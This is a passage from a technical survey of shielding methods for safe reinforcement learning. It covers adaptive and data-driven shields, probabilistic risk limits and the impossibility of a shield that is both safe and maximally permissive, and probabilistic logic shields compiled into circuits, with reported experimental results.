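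In a version of *Seaquest* where oxygen sometimes ran out twice as fast as assumed, the fixed shield failed in every test episode, while the adaptive shield never failed. The adaptive shield's average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield built from the repaired rules from the start. Two algorithms that learn to respect a safety constraint without a shield were also safe, but they played so cautiously that they scored only about 20.

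The success rates measure compliance with the repaired rules, which in the mine are weaker than the original ones. That is reasonable when the original rules are impossible to satisfy. But the repair algorithm doesn't compare the harm of a flood with the harm of an explosion, so operators would want to decide beforehand which rules it may weaken. They can at least inspect the repairs, which are readable formulas. A harder problem is that the system reacts only after an assumption has failed, as with the worn valve, and pausing the agent doesn't stop the water. Georgescu and colleagues also warn that repair can become slow for large specifications.

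### Building the abstraction from data

If nobody knows the environment well enough to write an abstraction, a program can estimate one from recorded experience. The danger is that an estimate can err in either direction. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, make theirs err towards refusal. In the simplest version, they estimate for each state x and action u the probability that the next state will still be in a candidate safe set. They then subtract a margin that is larger where the data are sparse:

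lower estimate(x, u) = estimate(x, u) − β × σ(x, u)

Here σ measures how uncertain the estimate is, and β sets the confidence level. For a tolerated risk ε, the program discards every state where no action has a lower estimate of at least 1 − ε. This shrinks the set, so the program recomputes the estimates and repeats the process until the set stops changing.

The margin is valid for a set fixed in advance, but a set that the program found by searching the data may have passed partly by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify the set with a second, independent dataset and accept the new shield only if the set passes.

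The method was tested on a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. For each of two learning algorithms, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the safe limits throughout without a shield, and all 30 did with one. With the shield, the number of runs that reached the top at least once rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm but fell from 23 to 20 for the other, probably because the shield blocked some of the fast movements that the climb requires.

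Thirty safe runs out of thirty are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. The experiment also used a hand-tuned margin, so it doesn't test the theoretical guarantee directly. That guarantee requires a small safe set to start from and a known list of features in which the transition probabilities are linear, whereas the tank's designers needed only the flow limits.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield for a set of possible transition probabilities instead of subtracting a margin, and proves that the shield is sound for every member of the set. The guarantee then requires only that the true probabilities are in the set.

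A shield can also improve as the agent explores. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program recomputes the shield as the agent gathers data. In most test environments, this led to about as many violations as an ideal shield used for comparison. The first update usually changed the shield so much that the agent in effect faced a new environment, and its rewards dropped until it adapted. This drop is a practical drawback of changing the shield, which the convergence argument requires to stay fixed.

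### When the shield cannot observe everything

So far the shield has had the exact water level. Suppose the gauge can be wrong by up to 2 litres. A reading of 92 then means the true level is between 90 and 94. Opening is unsafe above 93, so the shield has to forbid it.

Earlier readings can narrow the range of possible levels. If the gauge showed 90 a second ago, the true level was between 88 and 92. The valve was closed, so the level can't have risen and is now at most 92. Together with the new reading, this leaves only levels between 90 and 92, so the shield can permit opening the valve. As with missing events in a trace, the shield keeps a list of all possible states and permits an action only if it is safe from every state on the list.

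However, the game now needs a state for each possible list, up to 2ⁿ − 1 if the original model has n states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces this number by dividing the environment into parts, such as the quarters of a map, and computing a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block unsafe exits. The agent may take an action only if every part's shield permits it.

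One of their tests is a maze with traps, where the agent can sense only whether it is on a trap, at the exit, or neither.

| States in the maze | Time for one shield | Time for shields in parts |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| 101 | 10 minutes | 55 seconds |
| 257 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 401 | timed out | 27 minutes |

Solving the tank game, which has 602 states and a perfect gauge, took less than a second. Partial observation therefore makes even small problems slow to solve, and splitting them into smaller parts only postpones the difficulty.

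Carr and colleagues' method requires only knowing which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities. If the model leaves out a transition that can happen, the true state may be missing from the list of possible states, and the shield can then allow the agent to break the rules.

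## Shields when some risk is allowed

The tank shield forbids any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. Suppose the inlet valve sticks open once in a million openings. A stuck valve can make the tank overflow, and a valve that never opens can let it run dry, so every state is losing and no shield exists. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, a robot in a slippery corridor with a pit. Without a shield, a robot trained only for reward falls into the pit in 12.5% of runs. A shield that forbids every chance of falling permits just 2% of the robot's actions.

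Designers can instead set a limit ν and require

Pr(the system ever reaches a bad state) ≤ ν

This is probabilistic safety, and setting ν = 0 gives the classical rule. For larger ν, no single trace can break the rule, because a robot may fall even if its policy has only a 1% risk of falling. The specification therefore allows or forbids whole policies. A conservative shield lets only safe policies through unchanged, while a liberal shield lets through all safe policies and some unsafe ones.

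### Measuring the risk of an action

From the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, a program can compute the lowest achievable risk V(s) from every state s. For bad states, V(s) = 1. For all others,

V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

The sum inside the minimum is the risk of action a if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The usual program starts with V = 0 for all states that aren't bad and applies the formula repeatedly. The values rise towards the true ones, so a program that stops early underestimates the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses a method that also computes upper bounds, which keeps the shield conservative.

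### Small risks that add up

A δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available. It permits action a in state s if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ V(s)

With δ = 0.5, an action's risk may be at most twice the lowest achievable risk. An additive version limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

Heck and colleagues show how this fails with a three-stage example in which the risk limit is 20%. In each of the first two stages, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one that causes harm with a probability of 10%. The third stage offers no choice and causes harm with a probability of 10%. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 10% at every stage. A risky action in the first stage raises it to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is less than double, so the δ-shield permits it. The shield also permits the risky action in the second stage because the numbers are the same. An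 agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds the limit.

The second risky action is acceptable only if the agent avoided the first. A shield that uses only the current state can't check this, so it either permits too much risk or blocks some safe policies.

A δ-shield can also be too permissive or too strict about a single decision. If the limit is 10% and the safest action has a risk of 10%, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits an action with a risk of 15%, which exceeds the limit. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, even where no policy could exceed the limit. A δ-shield is therefore neither a conservative nor a liberal approximation.

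### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function of the agent's proposed choice and the history so far, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. This definition covers most shields in the literature, including those written as probabilistic logic programs. A shield is *safe* if every agent using it stays within the risk limit ν, and *maximally permissive* if it never interferes with an agent that would stay within the limit without it. The classical shield has both properties when ν = 0. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield has both properties in some environments.

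The proof needs only a coin flip. Heads sends the agent into room 1 and tails into room 2. Each room offers one harmless action and one fatal action, and the limit is 0.5. Consider three agents:

- Agent A takes the fatal action only in room 1, so its risk is 0.5.
- Agent B takes the fatal action only in room 2, so its risk is also 0.5.
- Agent C takes the fatal action in both rooms, so its risk is 1.

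A maximally permissive shield must let agent A take the fatal action in room 1. Agent C arrives there with the same history and proposes the same action, so the shield must let agent C take it too. The same argument applies to agents B and C in room 2. The shield therefore never changes agent C's actions, and agent C always dies, so the shield is not safe.

Adding a lottery before the coin flip extends the proof to other limits. For a limit of 10%, suppose the lottery causes harm with a probability of 5%, leads to the coin flip with a probability of 10%, and otherwise ends safely. The total risk is then at most 10% exactly when the risk after the coin flip is at most 50%.

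The rule limits a total over all possible runs, but the shield observes only one of them. More computing time or memory would not help, because neither would reveal what the agent would have done in the other room.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can still make a fixed assumption about the runs it doesn't observe. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in all of them. At each step it adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken so far:

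incurred risk = Σ Pr(history up to step k) × (risk of the choice at step k − V(s_k))

The shield permits a choice as long as this sum is at most ν − V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. In the three-stage example, this allowance is 20% − 10% = 10%. A risky action in the first stage adds 9% to the sum. A second one would add 0.9 × 9% = 8.1% and exceed the allowance, so the shield blocks it.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in all other runs. It adds up how much the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible risk, and permits every action once that risk is within the limit. In the example, the highest risk is 27.1% and the limit is 20%, so the agent has to lower the risk by at least 7.1 percentage points. A safe action in the first stage lowers it by 8.1 points, so the shield permits any action after that.

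| First stage | Second stage | Total risk | δ-shield | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 10% | permits | permits | permits |
| safe | risky | 19% | permits | permits | permits |
| risky | safe | 19% | permits | permits | blocks first action |
| risky | risky | 27.1% | permits | blocks second action | blocks first action |

The optimistic shield makes no mistake here, because only one run continues past each stage. In the two-room example, the pessimistic shield blocks both fatal actions, while the optimistic shield permits both because it evaluates each room as if the agent would have been careful in the other.

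Heck and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The optimistic shield is maximally permissive, and it guarantees only that the choices it has allowed in the current run could belong to some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is safe, and it blocks a choice only if the run so far could belong to an unsafe policy. In the terminology used for logical theories, the optimistic shield is an upper bound on the set of safe policies and the pessimistic shield is a lower bound. Both need little computation at runtime because they can keep a running total instead of the full history.

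### Saturated shields and how to build them from logs

The pessimistic shield forbids more than safety requires. In the two-room example, a shield could permit the fatal action in room 1 and forbid it in room 2. Its risk would be at most 0.5, and it couldn't permit anything more without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*.

There are usually many saturated shields. If an agent takes the fatal action with probability p in room 1 and q in room 2, its risk is (p + q)/2, so it is safe when p + q ≤ 1. For any c between 0 and 1, a shield that permits p up to c and q up to 1 − c is saturated. None of these shields is more permissive than another, so designers have to decide where to allow the risk. Every safe policy passes at least one saturated shield. The proof that saturated shields always exist relies on the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm for finding one.

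Heck and colleagues approximate a saturated shield with logs of an agent's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next logged history and the choice that the agent proposed there.
3. Permit that choice provisionally, and compute the highest risk that any agent could now have behind the shield.
4. Keep the permission if this risk is at most ν, and withdraw it otherwise.

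The shield is safe after every round and becomes more permissive as the log grows. Which actions it permits depends on the order of the entries. If the fatal action in room 1 comes first, the shield permits it and must later block the one in room 2. An unimportant early entry can therefore use up the allowed risk that a more useful later action needs.

The shield can also come to permit more choices while the agent is operating. It blocks a new choice the first time, then permits it from the next episode on if that is safe. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. In a run that reaches room 1, the update would permit the fatal action there, and in a run that reaches room 2, it would permit the fatal action in that room. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but an agent that always takes the fatal action would die in every run.

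### Tests of permissiveness and cost

Heck and colleagues tested shields on the corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. These environments have between 15 and about 87,000 states. In each, they used a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and a random one. For each shield, the table gives the agent's risk when using that shield, then the share of actions the shield permitted. The last column gives results for shields built from one million logged steps.

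| Problem and agent | Limit | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10%; 20% |
| Power, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 5%; 85% |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 20%; 66% |
| Small drone grid, random | 20% | 96.2% | 0%; 72% | 5.2%; 84% | 0%; 72% |
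| Large drone grid, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 20%; 74% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of 36 combinations of problem, agent and limit. It often behaved like either the classical shield or no shield. The original ratio-based version permitted no risk in any problem, because every problem had a policy with zero risk and any multiple of zero is zero.

The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one. The optimistic shield let the greedy agent on the large drone grid reach a risk of 58.6%, against a limit of 20%. This happened because the formula for incurred risk weights each choice by the probability of the history that led to it, and after many random events any particular history is very unlikely. If that probability is 0.1%, even an action that is certain to be fatal adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the total.

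The shields built from logs stayed within every limit and usually permitted more actions than the other safe shields. They did not help the random agent on the small drone grid, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history. A version that ignored history permitted 81% of that agent's actions at a risk of 2.7%. For the greedy agent on the same grid, ignoring history reduced the share of permitted actions from 66% to 24%. Heck and colleagues tested each shield on the same agent whose logs they had used to build it, so a different agent would probably face more false refusals at first. In most cases, about 40,000 logged steps brought a shield close to its final permissiveness.

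On one processor core, the simulator handled 2,200 to 2,900 actions per second with a classical shield, 1,600 to 2,300 with shields built from logs in advance, and 700 to 1,800 with shields that grew during operation. Memory use stayed below 500 megabytes. Processing is slower in long episodes. With 200 steps instead of 50, the growing shield on the small drone grid slowed from about 700 actions per second to 300.

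### Risk thresholds in MiniGrid

Ready-made tools mostly use a simpler test, which permits an action if its risk is below a fixed threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides this test for MiniGrid, a popular library of small grid worlds, and generates the model of each world automatically. If no action passes the test, the shield permits the least risky ones.

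In their first test, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. They compared shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% against no shield, averaging five training runs for each. Both shields kept the agent away from the lava, at a distance that depended on the threshold. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell into the lava throughout training.

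In the second test, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed the opponent would make the worst possible moves. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while the opponent kept catching the unshielded agent, which earned little reward.

Pranger and Könighofer's statement that the shield provably enforces the threshold is true of each action followed by the safest possible behaviour, but not of a whole run. In the three-stage example, a threshold of 20% would permit both risky actions, because each has a measured risk of 19%. An agent that takes fifty separate 1% risks, each with a perfectly safe continuation available, meets a 1% threshold every time but has a 39.5% chance of coming to harm over the run. Operators who need a limit for the whole run would have to set the threshold much lower or track past risk.

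### Asking the agent to budget its risk

The impossibility theorem assumes that the agent submits only its next choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also ask for a plan. The agent starts with a risk budget of ν. With each action, it names the budget v(s′) that it will have in every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the action if the average budget does not rise,

Σ P(s, a, s′) × v(s′) ≤ current budget

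and if no state gets less than its lowest achievable risk V(s′).

In the two-room example, the agent has a budget of 0.5 before the coin flip. It can assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. It may then take the fatal action in room 1 but not in room 2. Agents A and B can each submit a plan that suits them, but agent C would need 1 in both rooms, which averages 1 and exceeds the budget.

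The safety proof uses the average budget over all runs, which starts at ν and never rises. A bad state requires a budget of 1, and no budget is negative, so the share of runs in a bad state can't exceed ν. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if the values V are exact, the best policy behind the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

The experiments used limits from 0.1% to 5% on problems with up to about 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limits during and after training, and collected more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for constrained learning. They learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly when the direct route was too dangerous and they had to find a detour. The method requires someone to supply the budgets, so operators can't simply put this shield around a finished agent that proposes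 only actions.

### When the probabilities are unknown

All these shields need the transition probabilities, and estimates from data can be wrong. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute an interval around each estimate and use the worst probabilities within the intervals. After N observations of an action in a state, the margin on each side is

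√(ln(2/d) / (2N))

where d is the tolerated chance that the interval misses the true value. With d = 0.1%, a thousand observations give a margin of about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 38,000. On most of their four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case rewards. It judges each state separately and ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable, so small risks can still add up.

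*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines such intervals with risk budgets, which does limit the total risk, and the agent stays within the limit with 95% confidence. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When samples were few, shields based on plain estimates often broke the limit, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within it, but with very little data the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small risk, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the experiments.

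Samples alone can't rule out a transition that has never occurred. The method therefore requires either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for all of them. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, the chance that 1,000 samples miss a particular one is at most about 4 in 100,000.

Both methods collect their data before the agent starts training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses data from the training runs themselves, which makes it harder to choose how cautious the shield should be. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show it to be safe. An optimistic reading of the interval permits it. The method mostly uses the robust reading, but in 5% of steps the agent picks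 a random action from all those available, including those the shield forbids. Without these exceptions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. With them, the shield doesn't cover all of training.

The shield permits an action if the risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%, and falls back on roughly the safest actions if none qualifies. After training, between 0% and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe in four environments, and 8.3% were unsafe in the fifth, a simulation of collision avoidance between aircraft. The other aircraft moves at random, so the program needed more data to learn its behaviour, and the shield mostly relied on its fallback. The robust reading did not produce the safest policies in this environment, because it kept the agent on the first route that looked acceptable.

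The number of steps the shield looks ahead made a large difference in two environments. In one, the agent chooses between two long roads, and the more rewarding road is dangerous. In the other, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in.

| Steps ahead | Two roads: unsafe episodes | Two roads: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
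| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Without a shield, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe on the roads and 99.2% at the gravity well. On the roads, a shield with a lookahead of up to 75 steps was no better than none, because it permitted the dangerous road at the junction, after which no safe action remained. At the gravity well, a shield computed from the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes. The learned shield with the same 100-step lookahead was about as safe, but its wider margins reduced the reward by more than half.

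*ProSh* (2025) learns to estimate the risk without a model of the transitions. Its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and the theory covers only environments without randomness.

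## Safety rules compiled into circuits

The risk-tolerant shields need transition probabilities for the whole environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a short program to define when an action is unsafe. Neural networks estimate the probabilities of the facts in the program. A compiler translates the program into a circuit once, and the shield evaluates this circuit at every step with the latest probabilities.

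### From a program to a circuit

The programs are in ProbLog, a language that combines logical rules with probabilities. Take a car with three possible actions, and some invented numbers:

- The agent's policy is to brake with a probability of 10%, steer left with 30% and accelerate with 60%.
- A network that processes camera images estimates a 20% chance of an obstacle on the left and a 90% chance of one ahead.
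- The car crashes if it steers left with an obstacle on the left, or accelerates with one ahead. An action is safe if it causes no crash.

ProbLog finds the rules and facts that matter for the question "is the next step safe?" and turns them into a propositional formula:

brake ∨ (steer left ∧ ¬obstacle left) ∨ (accelerate ∧ ¬obstacle ahead)

It then replaces "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition:

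0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.4

The policy therefore has a 40% chance of a safe step. This arithmetic is correct because the formula has two properties that Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, describes:

- **Decomposability:** the inputs of an "and" share no facts. ProbLog treats separate facts as independent, so it can multiply their probabilities. If both inputs were the same fact with a probability of 0.5, the product would be 0.25 instead of 0.5.
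- **Determinism:** at most one input of an "or" is true at a time, so their probabilities add up. Here the car takes only one action.

A circuit with both properties is a d-DNNF, short for "deterministic decomposable negation normal form". Some calculations also need smoothness, meaning that all inputs of an "or" contain the same facts. A compiler can add a missing fact x as "x or not x". Evaluation goes through the circuit once, from inputs to output, so its running time is linear in the circuit's size.

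Most formulas don't start out in this form. For "there is an obstacle on the left or ahead", adding the probabilities double-counts the case where both are true and gives 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The compiler has to rewrite the formula as "on the left, or not on the left but ahead", which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. These case distinctions can make the circuit exponentially larger than the formula.

The circuit depends on the rules but not on the probabilities, so it works for all sensor readings. It can also be used to compute the safety of a single action. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) explains how to add evidence by setting some inputs to zero. If we rule out braking and steering in this way, the output is 0.06, the probability that the car accelerates and stays safe. Dividing by 0.6, the probability that the car accelerates,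 gives the safety of accelerating, 10%. One pass up the circuit and one down give the corresponding numbers for all actions.

### What compilation costs

Computing these probabilities is #P-complete, as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula, so compilation can take a long time. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF*, gave a leading compiler 900 seconds for each formula from the 2025 Model Counting Competition. The compiler finished 76 alone and 113 when the work was split among 127 parallel workers. Formulas from applications were easier. The compiler handled 172 out of 200 alone, and more than half took less than a second. Once a circuit existed, the average query often took less than a second.

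A safety program that looks several steps ahead is much harder to compile. Yang and colleagues measured this in a version of the video game *Pacman*, where the shield needs more sensors to detect more distant ghosts.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
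| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 seconds | 0.66 seconds |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 seconds | 27.39 seconds |

Evaluation time divided by circuit size is roughly the same in every row, so evaluation time grows linearly with circuit size. But the circuit for four steps is over 3,000 times as large as the circuit for one. Evaluating it takes 27 seconds, which is longer than compiling it takes and too long for a car to wait for a shield.

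### Risky actions become rarer

The shield doesn't approve or refuse actions. It changes the probabilities with which the agent chooses them. In state s, it first computes the safety of the whole policy π,

P(safe | s) = Σ over actions a of P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s)

and then the shielded policy π⁺:

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) / P(safe | s)

For the car, P(safe | s) is 0.4, so the shield divides each product by 0.4.

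| Action | Original policy | Safety of the action | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 25% |
| Steer left | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 60% |
| Accelerate | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 15% |

The chance of a safe step rises from 40% to 0.25 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 74.5%. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never lowers this chance. The new chance is the average of the squared safety probabilities divided by the average safety probability, and the average of squares is never less than the square of the average.

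The car still accelerates 15% of the time, even though this will probably cause a crash. The formula excludes an action only if its safety probability is exactly zero, so the shield isn't a conservative approximation. The shield also doubles how often the car steers left, which has a 20% chance of causing a crash, although braking would be perfectly safe. If the original policy always accelerated, the shield would change nothing, because it can't choose an action that the policy never takes.

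Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that these shields guarantee greater expected safety, but not safety at each step. They aren't liberal approximations either, since they change every policy that mixes safer and riskier actions, however small the risk. Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that no shield can both always enforce a risk limit and never interfere unnecessarily, and these shields do neither.

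Even the guarantee in expectation depends on the program and the networks. If a network fails to detect an obstacle, the shield may make the dangerous action more likely. The proof also compares the two policies in the same state, one step at a time, so it doesn't rule out the shielded agent ending up in more dangerous states later.

### The 2023 experiments

This shield's output changes smoothly with its inputs, so the learning algorithm can account for the shield's effect when it adjusts the policy, and can learn about the safety of all actions, not just the one the agent took. Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect safety information, their training method converges to an optimal policy.

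They tested it on three simulated tasks. In *Stars*, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid and has to avoid fires. In *Pacman*, the fires are ghosts that move. In *Car Racing*, the car has to stay off the grass. Each task had two versions, and each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The comparison included three other agents:

- PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a shield.
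- An agent with a rejecting shield, which blocks every action that it classifies as unsafe. It needs yes-or-no facts, so it rounds a 40% chance of fire down to "no fire".
- An agent with a rejecting shield that randomly lets some actions through unchecked.

The table shows the results with noisy sensors, whose accuracy was over 99% on 100 test images. The first number in each cell measures violations during training and the second measures reward at the end. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs between rows.

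| Task | No shield | Rejecting shield | Rejecting, with exceptions | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stars*, predictable moves | 0.90; 0.68 | 0.00; 0.61 | 0.03; 0.64 | 0.01; 0.74 |
| *Stars*, random moves | 0.89; 0.50 | 0.59; 0.43 | 0.52; 0.46 | 0.35; 0.46 |
| *Pacman*, one ghost | 0.92; 0.74 | 0.72; 0.71 | 0.65; 0.75 | 0.65; 0.71 |
| *Pacman*, two ghosts | 0.82; 0.56 | 0.67; 0.46 | 0.62; 0.51 | 0.59; 0.62 |
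| *Car Racing*, smoother track | 0.60; 0.77 | 0.82; 0.83 | 0.47; 0.88 | 0.18; 0.83 |
| *Car Racing*, curvier track | 0.55; 0.58 | 0.51; 0.67 | 0.45; 0.70 | 0.17; 0.74 |

Averaged over the six rows, the violation score was 0.78 without a shield, 0.55 with the rejecting shield and 0.33 with the probabilistic logic shield, which also had the highest average reward. Shielding reduced violations but did not eliminate them. In *Pacman* with one ghost, a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 4,500 violations during training, compared with 6,400 for the unshielded agent.

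On the smoother track, the rejecting shield led to more violations than using no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detect grass next to the car, but the rules don't account for the car's speed or inertia. The probabilistic logic shield used the same rules and did much better. Much of its advantage over the rejecting shield came from a training penalty for unsafe policies. Without the penalty, its average violation score was 0.49 instead of 0.33.

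Looking further ahead also lowered the violation score in *Pacman*, from 0.82 with one step to 0.65 with two and 0.57 with three. Yang and colleagues report no score for four steps.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extended the method to longer periods without enlarging the circuit. Their agent chooses between options, which are behaviours of several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of an option is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

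P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … × P(safe | s_T−1, a_T−1)]

Here T is the number of steps the option takes. If each of an option's 20 steps is 99% safe, the option is about 82% safe.

Calculating this product in advance would require a model of the environment. Ascari and colleagues instead train a neural network, the critic, to estimate it from experience. After each step from s to s′, they move the critic's estimate for s towards

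P(safe | s, a) × (β + (1 − β) × estimate for s′)

where β is the probability that the option ends at s′. The one-step circuit supplies P(safe | s, a). The shield then reweights options with the same formula as before. Ascari and colleagues prove that the true safety values are the only solution of the underlying equation if options have a maximum length. The proof doesn't limit the critic's error.

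The tests used two city maps in the LogiCity simulator, where the car could move in four directions. In half of the episodes, pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The larger map also had a forbidden military zone. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous action with 30% probability, to simulate inertia. The rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, so these tests don't show how well the method works when perception is poor.

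Ascari and colleagues tested a pretrained critic and one trained jointly with the agent. On the smaller map, all methods learned to reach the goal, and the pretrained critic reduced violations by 98% compared with the one-step shield, while the jointly trained critic reduced them by 75%. On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Only two of the five comparison methods learned to reach it, and both used options without a shield. The pretrained critic had almost no violations on this map, and the jointly trained critic had 87% and 83% fewer than those two methods.

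The lower figures are more relevant for a system without a simulator, because pretraining requires data from trying options, including dangerous ones. The reweighting also does little against moderate risks. If the policy gives equal probability to an option that is 82% safe and one that is perfectly safe, the shielded agent still picks the riskier one 45% of the time. In the tests, dangerous options often led straight to pedestrians or into the military zone, so the critic could rate their safety close to zero.

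### Smaller circuits through approximation

Learning a critic avoids larger circuits but loses exact probabilities. Designers can instead compile an approximation of the rule. Unlike Horn clauses, d-DNNFs can express every rule, so designers can choose how much error to accept to get a smaller circuit.

Exact circuits are sometimes unavoidably large. *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (Beame and Liew, 2015) proves exponential lower bounds on their size, including some for ordinary database queries. The bounds cover sentential decision diagrams, which ProbLog uses, according to *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019). The proofs don't rely on unproved assumptions, so no faster algorithm can remove the bounds.

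De Colnet and Mengel (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, ask whether tolerating errors helps. Let f be the rule and g the approximation, with a value of 1 for "allowed". They distinguish two standards:

- **Weak approximation:** Pr(f ≠ g) ≤ ε
- **Strong approximation:** Pr(f ≠ g) ≤ ε × Pr(f = 1)

Suppose a rule about 40 facts allows a million of the trillion possible assignments, and all assignments are equally likely. A monitor that refuses everything is useless, but it counts as an excellent weak approximation because it is wrong in only one case in a million. Češka and colleagues' error measure for network filters has the same flaw. A strong approximation with ε = 5% can make at most 50,000 errors. A conservative circuit could refuse up to 5% of the allowed assignments, and a liberal one could accept up to 50,000 forbidden ones.

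De Colnet and Mengel show that, for any ε below one half, weakly approximating some rules requires a d-DNNF of exponential size. For any ε below 1, strong approximation also requires exponential size for some rules, even some where refusing everything is a good weak approximation.

Their hard rules for strong approximation consist of parity checks, each of which requires an even number of facts in some group to be true. A d-DNNF with K gates divides the assignments it accepts into at most K blocks. Each block splits the facts into two large groups, and its conditions on one group don't depend on the other. Parity checks link the two groups, so a block without errors can cover only a small part of the rule. Larger blocks don't help, because beyond the largest error-free part of a block, each additional correct assignment comes with at least one wrong one. With m suitable checks, the circuit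 needs at least

K ≥ (1 − ε) × 2^m / 4

gates. Allowing errors equal to half the allowed set therefore only halves the minimum size. The proof uses one check for every 100 facts, so the bound is only 256 × (1 − ε) gates for 1,000 facts but about 3 × 10²⁹ × (1 − ε) for 10,000. These rules are artificial, and a monitor that knows all the facts can check each parity directly. The theorem rules out a method that works for every rule, but typical safety rules may still have small approximations.

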